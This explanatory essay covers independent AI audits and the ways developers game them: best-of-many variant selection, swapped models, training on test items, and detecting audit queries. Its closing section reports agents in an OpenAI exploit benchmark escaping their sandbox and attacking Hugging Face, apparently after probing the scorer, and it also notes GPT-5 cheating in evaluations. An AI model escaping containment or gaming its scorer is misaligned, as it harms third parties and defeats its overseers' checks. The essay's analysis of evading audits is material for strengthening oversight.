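# How independent audits of AI systems are designed to resist gaming

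## What an independent audit of an AI system is

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside party (the auditor) tests the system or checks the developer's claims about it, then reports a conclusion. The audit is done on behalf of people who depend on the system and cannot test it themselves. Buyers, insurers and regulators can use the conclusion much as investors use an accountant's opinion on a company's books. The practice is new. California's governor signed a law on standards for "independent verification organizations" only in September 2026, and evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

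A developer has reasons to want a good audit result, but some ways of getting one don't make the system safer. Gaming is any step that improves the audit result without improving the property the audit should measure.

Auditors in older industries sort audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or business partner examines a supplier, as when a bank tests a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no stake in the outcome, and only this kind counts as independent. Some companies have internal audit departments that are separate from their product teams and call them independent, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does not count them as independent.

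That January 2026 report has 48 authors and is the source of much of the field's current vocabulary. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly headed policy at OpenAI and published the report alongside the launch of AVERI, his institute for independent AI audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The report is a proposal from people who want more auditing, not a set of rules from a regulator.

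### Evaluation and verification

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. An auditor who measures how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is evaluating it. If the developer has announced that the chatbot refused 98 per cent of such requests in an internal test, an auditor who repeats that test or reads its logs is verifying the announcement. The announcement could be true even if the chatbot is unsafe, because the internal test may have been too easy.

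An audit can include both verification and evaluation. The report defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best), the report also requires the auditor to have deep access to non-public information. Most published third-party testing does not meet that condition. It also focuses heavily on evaluation, partly because developers have rarely made claims specific enough to verify.

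### What the auditor takes on trust

No auditor checks everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ most clearly in what the auditor still has to assume.

| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The developer's own statements, largely at face value | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
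| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the areas sampled represent the rest, and that the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has a wholly new evasion technique, and that long-studied cryptography holds | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

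At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system for a few weeks and can catch glaring gaps between the developer's stated policies and its documentation, but not gaps between the documentation and what staff actually do. The auditor can also miss dangerous abilities that show up only under skilled elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test). At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's internal tests, interviews staff and checks that the model under test is the one in public use, which is enough to expose a developer that published only its favourable results. At AAL-3 the auditor can inspect every process and decision, but the paper acknowledges that a very sceptical party would still not rely on the audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control, such as tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and destructive testing of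 sample chips.

The report recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2. It also describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, so the dates in the table are best read as hopes that depend on funding. This matters for gaming because the two levels within reach both assume a developer that may be careless but is not trying to deceive.

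Since January, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment window was one month, which is typical of AAL-1, but the assessment covered far more than the single system expected at that level.

### What the auditor can see

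Auditors can have different degrees of access to an AI system. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) or the probabilities it assigned to different words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its internal activity as it runs. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and versions of the model without its usual refusals.

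According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an auditor with white-box access can mount stronger attacks, interpret what the model is doing, and fine-tune it (train it further) to see what emerges. Documents about training and deployment also help the auditor target the tests. If a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, black-box testing can measure how often it does so. An auditor who can also test a version without refusals can find out what the chatbot would be able to explain if someone got past them.

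*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the particular system in question and works regardless of how the system works internally. Black-box results are faithful to the system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor reaches the same system, with the same instructions and filters, that ordinary users get, so the paper goes too far when it claims that they are guaranteed to be faithful. Brundage and colleagues report that, in evaluators' experience, some developers substituted weaker versions of a model under heavy load without saying so, and others updated the model halfway through an evaluation.

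### One audit from scope to verdict

An invented example shows how many decisions go into a single percentage. A developer sells a chatbot and says that it refuses dangerous requests, and an auditor tests this claim. Each numbered item is a choice somebody makes.

1. Developer and auditor agree on the scope. "Dangerous" will cover weapons, poisons and computer break-ins. They leave out self-harm because the auditor has no clinician on the team.
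2. The developer offers a model version. It has one on sale, a cheaper one for free accounts and a successor in internal use, and it offers the one on sale.
3. The auditor asks for the safeguards as customers have them. These are the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and a filter that blocks some inputs and outputs. The developer decides how strict the filter is.
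4. The auditor chooses the tools and settings, here no web search, no memory of earlier conversations and the default degree of randomness in the answers. The auditor also builds the harness, the software around the model that feeds it the requests and records what comes back.
5. The auditor assembles the candidate set, the large pool from which the test items will come. It holds 20,000 requests, all in English, each a single message.
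6. From that pool the auditor draws 400 requests by lot. These are the audit set, the items actually used.
7. The auditor decides how hard to push. Each request goes in once, in plain words, with no attempt at trickery. (Brundage and colleagues would object here: they want auditors to test safeguards under strong adversarial pressure.)
8. The auditor writes the grading rule. A reply that apologises and then supplies half the recipe counts as a failure. A second language model applies the rule, and a person checks one reply in ten.
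9. Somebody sets the pass mark. It might be a regulator, the auditor or the developer's own published policy. Here the chatbot passes if it complies with at most 5 per cent of dangerous requests.
10. The auditor runs the test. Eleven requests time out, and the auditor sends them again instead of counting them as refusals.
11. The developer reads the draft, which lists 19 failures, and disputes some of the grades. The auditor accepts three objections and rejects the rest. The count falls to 16.
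12. The auditor words the verdict and decides with the developer how much of it to publish.

The test configuration is everything the parties settle before the first request is sent, from the model version to the pass mark. Small changes to it can materially change how risky a system is, even if the underlying model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues give as examples a newly enabled tool, a relaxed filter threshold, and rules that send some users to a different model at certain times of day.

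An audit can give a graded rating instead of a pass or fail. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out four ratings. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and the second lowest is adequate access but a failure to meet baseline industry expectations. If any stage of the system's life receives the lowest rating, the overall rating is also the lowest. This rule is sensible because it stops a developer from earning a better rating by refusing access.

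### What a sample can tell

The chatbot complied with 16 of 400 requests, or 4 per cent. The auditor would like to know the rate for all 20,000. A random sample estimates it, with an error that statistics can bound. If the share of failures in a sample of $n$ items is $p$, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.04$ and $n = 400$, the standard error is just under one percentage point. Roughly 95 per cent of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, so the rate probably lies between 2 and 6 per cent. The pass mark of 5 per cent falls inside that range, so the result depends on whether only the estimate or the whole range must fall below the mark. The ninth choice left this open.

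More items narrow the range, but slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many items. With 1,600 requests and the same 4 per cent, the range would run from about 3.0 to just under 5.0 per cent, and the chatbot would pass on either reading.

Even if the chatbot had refused all 400 requests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.75 per cent. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$ when none of $n$ tests fails.) At that rate, it would give 7,500 dangerous answers to a million dangerous requests.

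These calculations hold only for the population sampled, which in the example is single English messages in plain words, sent to one version of the chatbot under one set of settings. The 4 per cent figure does not cover requests in Welsh, or a patient user who works up to the dangerous question over twenty messages. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. A person with bad intentions also does not pick requests at random. If all 16 failures concern one poison, someone who wants that poison may succeed nearly every time.

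### Known tests and hidden tests

Now suppose the developer learns in advance which 400 requests the auditor will use. Its engineers find the 16 that the chatbot answers and block only those. The measured failure rate drops to zero. But if the chatbot originally answered 800 requests in the full candidate set, or 4 per cent, it still answers 784, or 3.92 per cent. The sampling formula no longer applies, because it is valid only if the developer treated the sampled requests like all the others.

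Brundage and colleagues discuss this danger in terms of Goodhart's Law, the observation that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it stood for. Among other remedies, they recommend that auditors choose their own metrics and methods instead of confirming the developer's, and that tests run in environments where the developer can neither watch nor interfere. They also say that developers should promise not to view, keep or train on test items without the auditor's consent, and that auditors should consider planting marked data in the test sets to detect such training later. Brundage and colleagues admit that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data.

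The report also calls for audits that others can reproduce, with criteria that allow comparison between companies. These aims conflict with secrecy. If an auditor publishes the 400 requests and the grading rule, anyone can look for bad items or lenient grades, but the next developer can prepare for them. If the auditor keeps them hidden, the public has to trust that the items were fair. The report exempts techniques unique to an auditor from its demand for reproducibility, which protects the test but leaves outsiders with less to check.

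Drawing a fresh random sample for each audit makes the audit harder to prepare for, but it also makes results harder to compare. If two chatbots both fail on exactly 4 per cent of the candidate set, and each is tested on its own random draw of 400 requests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points, so one could easily score 3 per cent and the other 5 by luck. Using the same 400 for both removes some of that luck, since a hard draw is hard for both, but the items then have to stay secret until the second audit is over. Audits are already difficult to compare, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, attributes much of the difficulty to a lack of technical standards, which leaves each assessor to design its tests differently.

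## How a developer can pass an audit without meeting its standard

A developer that blocks only the 16 requests its chatbot failed must know the audit set in advance. Other ways of improving a result require much less knowledge, and one requires no knowledge of the questions. The table sorts six methods by what the developer must know and what it must control, because an auditor can try to take away either.

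| Method | What the developer must know | What it must control | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting the best of many variants | Its own scores | How many attempts it makes, and which one counts | A record of every attempt, or a fresh test of the winner |
| Obtaining favourable settings | What kind of test is coming | Part of the test configuration | Settings that the auditor fixes and publishes |
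| Submitting a different model | Which copy or connection the auditor will use, and when | What runs there | Access through the ordinary product, at unannounced times |
| Training towards known test items | The items, or a good sample of similar ones | The training data | New items that the developer has never received |
| Correcting only what the auditor will look at | Where the auditor will look | Content or behaviour in those places | Searches that the developer cannot predict |
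| Recognising audit queries and answering them differently | Which queries come from the auditor, as they arrive | The individual answers | Queries that look like everyone else's |

### Taking the test many times

If the chatbot's true failure rate is 6 per cent, above the pass mark of 5 per cent, it will still fail 20 or fewer of 400 randomly drawn requests, and so pass, a little under a quarter of the time. If the developer can enter ten near-identical versions, each tested on its own draw, and report only the best result, it will get at least one pass more than nine times in ten without altering any answers or seeing the questions beforehand.

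The best evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the company LMArena. A member of the public types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. It gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the Arena shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, or 43 with the separate leaderboard for vision. Google had 10. Developers could see how their variants scored and did not have to publish the losers. (Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, so they are criticising a contest in which they compete.)

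The bias follows from simple statistics. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$, and the scores vary at all, then for two or more variants

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

The best of several measured scores is on average higher than a typical one. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 10 averages about $1.5\sigma$ above the mean, the best of 20 about $1.9\sigma$ and the best of 50 about $2.2\sigma$.

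How much this matters depends on $\sigma$, and the two sides disagree widely about its size. Singh and colleagues report from a simulation that 20 variants raise the best score by about 50 points, but their summary of the same work gives about 100 points for 10 variants. These figures imply standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points, so they can't both describe the same set-up. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the critics picked the variance arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of about 5. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning just under 52 per cent of contests, and a 100-point lead 64 per cent.

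Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replies that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is noise. This is correct, but the complaint still holds, because a developer that keeps only its best score benefits from that noise.

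LMArena argues more convincingly that the gain doesn't last, because people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes pull a lucky score back towards the true one. An audit that ends with its verdict has no such correction. New votes also correct only for luck. If one of 27 variants really does please Arena voters more than the others, it will keep scoring higher, whether or not it is better at anything else.

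The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena says that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer can test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more. For an auditor, the number of attempts matters more than whether other developers had the same chance. In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this leaves out the main point, which is that the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

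Singh and colleagues want every result published permanently and each developer limited to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena promised a milder rule. If a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena will label the winner's score "provisional" until that variant has collected 2,000 fresh votes. An auditor could copy either idea, and testing the chosen version again on a new random draw would probably take the fewest resources.

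### Choosing the settings, or the model

Even a developer that knows only what kind of test is coming can ask for conditions that favor its model. In a test of refusals, running the model with a stricter filter than customers get will lower the failure rate. In a test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, the developer gains from a poor harness or too little time for elicitation, because the model then looks less capable than it is.

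Readers of published reports usually can't rule out that a developer obtained lenient settings, because the reports disclose so little about the audit's terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside testers, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.35 for the auditor's access and resources, which includes whether the safeguards were on, and 0.15 for how the auditor was chosen and paid. These grades measure disclosure and don't show that anyone obtained lenient settings.

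A developer can go further and submit a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025 an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public. In response, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised new rules. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference". The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that puts it in 32nd place.

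Meta described the entry as a chat-optimised version it had been experimenting with. A few weeks later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of the Arena, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was arguing that such benchmarks are easy to game and that Meta should pay more attention to its products. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account is consistent with what Zuckerberg had already said about the Arena.

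By September 2025, LMArena admitted only generally available models to its leaderboard (LMArena, 2025). This rule excludes openly customised models, but someone still has to check that the model LMArena connects to is the one sold to the public.

A developer can also make the swap after the test, and then it needs to know only when testing ends. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later firmware update. HP delayed the change until several months after the update to make detection less likely.

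### Preparing for questions known in advance

Developers can game a test by training on its items, which is the familiar case, or on plenty of similar ones. They can prepare this way even for Chatbot Arena, where anyone can ask anything, because some prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025, or about 9 per cent counting near-duplicates.

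To measure how much training on Arena prompts helps, the researchers trained three copies of a model that differed only in the share of training data from the Arena. They compared each copy with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons, the copy with 30 per cent Arena data won 42.7 per cent, and the copy with 70 per cent won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 respectively.

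Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena, but the experiment only partly supports this. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set judged by a language model rather than by people, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the live leaderboard. MMLU is also an odd choice of control, since there is little reason to expect practice at open-ended conversation to improve multiple-choice answers. A fresh set of conversations from people who don't use the Arena would have better tested whether the model had improved for ordinary users.

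Developers also collect prompts as a by-product of testing on the Arena, because a model that runs on its developer's own servers receives every prompt there. When Singh and colleagues went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Repeated attempts therefore help a developer both through luck and through what it learns about the questions. An auditor can remove the second advantage by running the model on machines that the developer cannot read, or by never reusing an item the developer has seen.

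When an audit examines content, the developer can clean up the places where the auditor will look. Reuters described such a case from internal Meta documents (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024, Japanese regulators, upset by a flood of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. One Meta document described these searches as a "simple test" of the company's work against scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's Japanese users searched for most, repeatedly ran those searches, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in one week, and none in its last four days.

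Meta had feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. The company estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus as much as 4.8 per cent of its revenue. Japan did not impose the rule. The clean-up may not have been the reason, and the ministry responsible declined to comment, but Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and India. Meta also changed the library, the tool used to measure the problem, so that searches returned only active ads by default, which hid the fraudulent ads it had already blocked.

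Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this. He said staff deleted the ads from the platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by half worldwide in a year. Stone is right that the deletions were real, and people in Japan were better off without those ads. But staff found the ads with the search terms regulators used, so getting no results for those terms is poor evidence about ads that used other words. The worldwide fall in user reports doesn't show whether scam ads fell in Japan either.

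Meta could do this because the regulators ran their searches through Meta's own search box. Taiwan's government has built an AI system to scan ads on the platform, and a tool like that can work without revealing its search terms to Meta.

### Recognising the test as it happens

The diesel emissions scandal is the standard example of a product that performs well only when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued Volkswagen a notice of violation over software that detected when a car was on a dynamometer, the rolling test bed that laboratories use, and adjusted the engine to lower its emissions. The same car emitted far more on the road. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) traces the discovery to West Virginia University researchers who measured emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test. According to Kovařík and colleagues, some smartphones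 have likewise boosted their performance when they detected a common benchmark.

An AI developer is often better placed to game an audit than a carmaker, because the auditor's questions pass through its servers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that audits for regulators are usually announced or easy to detect. They consider a developer that leaves its model unchanged but alters some of the answers before they reach the auditor. In a test of whether a system treats two groups equally, the developer can often infer which group each query concerns and alter answers to make the groups' results look more equal. Changing as few as two answers in 400 can hide a small disparity.

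A developer may recognise an audit from the auditor's account or connection, the format of the questions, or a mix of topics that no real customer would send. Ferrara suggests varying these signals from one run to the next. He also proposes detecting special treatment of audits by keeping the task fixed, changing one suspected cue at a time, and checking whether the answers change. He offers no experimental validation, and the method can find only the cues that the auditor thought to vary. The same cues matter if a model has learned to recognise tests without its developer's help.

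### Whether one definition covers every method

The legal term for Volkswagen's software is a "defeat device", and both US and EU law define it. Ferrara argues that many known failures of AI testing share its structure. Let $M$ be the system, and let $\varphi$ be the stated pass criterion, such as the share of dangerous requests refused. The system contains a defeat device if some property $\pi$ of its inputs meets three conditions:

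1. There is a discriminator. The property $\pi$ turns up at different rates in testing and in use, so it can tell the two apart.
2. There is a swap. $M$ behaves differently when $\pi$ is present, and neither the system nor its operator has declared this.
3. There is a gap. The system does better on the stated criterion in testing than in use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{eval}}[\varphi(M)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\varphi(M)] \ge \Delta > 0$$

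The definition separates the stated criterion from its purpose. Volkswagen's cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory without serving its purpose, which was to reduce pollution on the road. The definition also doesn't require intent, so it can apply to behaviour that nobody designed.

A developer can pass an audit without meeting its standard by recognising audit queries and altering the answers. It can also train the model on known test items, a method Ferrara includes. The model then does better on the inputs it has memorised, which are common in the test and rare elsewhere.

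Selective correction fits only if $M$ is Meta's whole process of policing ads, with the ads as its inputs. Meta applied a stricter check to ads that appeared in the regulators' searches than to other ads, and didn't announce it. But if $M$ is the Ad Library, there is no swap, because a regulator and a teenager who typed the same words would have seen the same results.

Ferrara calls the Maverick entry the cleanest documented case of a discriminator that works through metadata, meaning signals outside the question itself. Queries from the Arena went to one model, and the public got another. But the entry may not be a defeat device, because the definition requires concealment. Meta had put the word "experimental" in the entry's name, and Ferrara exempts safety filters whose operation is disclosed. One can answer that the label left out the important part, that the model was tuned for voters.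 Whether the entry counts therefore depends on how much a developer must disclose before a difference stops being concealed, which the definition doesn't specify.

The same difficulty arises with favourable settings. A filter that the developer secretly tightens for the audit is a defeat device. If the developer openly asks for a strict filter and the auditor agrees, the definition no longer applies because nothing is concealed, but the result is just as unrepresentative.

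A rule against defeat devices would not catch a developer who tests many variants of a chatbot and picks the one that scores best. The winning chatbot responds to the auditor as it does to everyone else, so its expected score is the same in testing and in use, and the gap in the formula is zero. The error is the difference between one lucky measurement and the expected score, and no inspection of the chatbot would reveal it. The rule would need a companion rule about counting attempts.

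The definition is also too broad. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot only in English, and the chatbot refuses dangerous requests more reliably in English than in Welsh. Language is a property of the input, its distribution differs between testing and use, the behaviour depends on it, and the gap favours the developer. If nobody has mentioned the difference, all three conditions hold. Ferrara wants to exclude accidental mismatches like this one on the ground that no input property drives the change in behaviour, but here language does. The auditor's choice of questions caused the problem, so it would be odd to hold the developer responsible.

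### Where legitimate preparation ends

Every serious developer tests its system before an audit and fixes what it finds, which is largely what audits are for. But a developer can slip from preparation into gaming without meaning to deceive anyone. In an ordinary case described by Singh and colleagues, a team has several candidate models that are about equally good overall, each stronger on different tasks, and picks the one with a clear lead on a prominent leaderboard. The leaderboard now overstates how good the chosen model is, even though nobody has cheated. Singh and colleagues also accept that private testing has valid uses, such as getting feedback on a model still in development. LMArena goes further and says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

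A useful question is whether users will get the improvement too, in the situations that the audit is meant to describe. Fixing the chatbot's answers about one poison passes if the fix covers the many ways of asking about it, and fails if it covers only the auditor's sentence. The Maverick entry fails on Zuckerberg's own account, since the public never got the tuning. Had Meta released the tuned version, the score would at least have described the product. One could still have asked whether voters were rewarding better answers or just livelier ones. (Users noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena entry, according to Digital Watch.)

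A developer's intent matters more for deciding on penalties than for interpreting a result, because an overfitted score misleads a buyer by the same amount whether or not the developer intended it. An auditor can therefore retest on new items without first accusing anyone.

Requests about elicitation are harder to judge. If an auditor tests a coding assistant with a clumsy harness that cuts off its answers, the developer can fairly complain, because customers don't use it that way. The developer can also fairly ask for particular prompt formats and tools if its customers have them too. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, a developer that helps the auditor get more out of the model risks a worse result, so it is more suspicious for the developer to stay quiet about a harness it knows to be poor.

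Even fair corrections can bias a result if only the developer requests them. In the invented audit, the developer's objections cut the count of failures from 19 to 16. Each correction may have been right, but the developer had no reason to dispute any of the 381 replies that counted as passes. If the grader had wrongly passed one in a hundred of those, about four failures went uncounted, and the true total was about 20, the pass mark. The auditor could guard against this by having a second grader recheck a random sample of all 400 replies without knowing which ones the developer had challenged.

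## Who chooses the test configuration, and how

An auditor who chooses the test settings can stop a developer from picking favourable ones. But auditors of the most advanced models mostly work by invitation, and the developer makes many of the decisions beforehand, including who does the audit, which model they test and how long they have. Within those limits, the auditor usually chooses the questions and the grading rule.

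### From picking the auditor to grading the answers

A developer can turn down an auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The freedom to refuse makes gaming easier, though a refusal isn't evidence of gaming. A developer that knows how several auditors work can pick the one whose tests suit its model, and readers of the report may never hear about the others. Developers also have few auditors to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

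Auditors often have to narrow the scope of their tests to fit the time available. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to test the Astra model for five business days before its release. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum working conditions for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and in the end got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Lack of time does the most damage in tests for dangerous abilities, because hurried attempts to draw out those abilities make a model look safer than it is.

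The developer also supplies the model version and negotiates with the auditor over its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rivals rather than independent auditors, faced the same choice about safeguards when they tested each other's public models in 2025. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. By the time they published, each company had released a newer model that it said had improved, but the exercise did not cover those models, so its results don't show whether they improved.

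Elicitation depends on the developer's help even when the auditor runs the test. Before GPT-5's release, METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR relied on OpenAI for both honest checklist answers and access to the model's reasoning.

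Auditors have the most control over test items and grading. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says that the outside evaluators it has previously worked with control their methods, criteria and conclusions. OpenAI says that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. These positions are compatible, but even an auditor with full control over its questions is limited by which model it receives and how many days it has to test it.

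Readers can judge all these choices only if the auditor publishes them. Staufer and colleagues, who found that evaluation reports disclose little about access and payment, propose that each report carry an "audit card". On it the auditor states:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work

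The auditor should justify its choices and state its assumptions and the limits of the results. The card should also list changes that would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues graded, 12 described the auditors' expertise, only three described their background, and eight stated no assumptions. AEF-1 disclosures now include some of this information, and the public knows about SecureBio's four days because SecureBio filled one in. Such a card lets readers discount a result obtained under lenient settings, though it doesn't prevent those settings from being used.

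### Worst-case, typical and deployed configurations

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the chatbot from the invented audit could help someone make a poison. In a worst-case configuration, the auditor switches off the filters, gives the model good tools and has experts write the prompts. The test then measures what the model is capable of, which is what matters if someone steals the weights or gets past the filters. OpenAI tests its models' hacking abilities without the filters it uses in its products, so it can measure the underlying ability and design safeguards to match.

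A typical configuration copies ordinary use, with default settings and the kinds of questions customers ask. The auditor learns how often the chatbot does harm in everyday use, but little about what a rare and determined attacker could get from it. In a deployed configuration, the auditor tests the product exactly as customers get it, including its filters, and can attack it as hard as the auditor likes. This is the right test of whether the safeguards work, but the result applies only until the developer changes them.

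A test result applies only to the configuration tested. Customers may be unable to get the recipe from the chatbot even if it gives the recipe with its filters off. If the filters block every request during a test, the model may still be able to produce the recipe, and someone may later find a way around the filters.

Worst-case tests have a weakness that their name hides. Let $R(c)$ be the model's success rate at a dangerous task under configuration $c$. The auditor tries a set $C$ of configurations, which is a small part of the set $A$ of all those that anybody could build. Then

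$$\max_{c \in C} R(c) \;\le\; \max_{c \in A} R(c)$$

Sampling error aside, the true worst case is therefore at least as bad as the worst case the auditor finds, and it may be worse. If the model fails at the task, that is reassuring only to the extent that the auditor tried as hard as a capable attacker would, and four business days may not be enough for that.

Switching safeguards off also makes the test itself more dangerous, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

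### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a given software flaw, inside an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models worked as agents, each copy using software tools to pursue its task on its own. Some of them escaped the environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have grown out of attempts to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

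METR's own report confirms the terms that critics of the investigation cite, and adds some details. Three investigators, two from METR's staff and one from Redwood Research under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't tell from these what the other agents were doing. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which included every agent whose transcript mentioned the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity.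 The check let the investigators test the developer's selection of evidence, though it couldn't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR thinks there was little of that.

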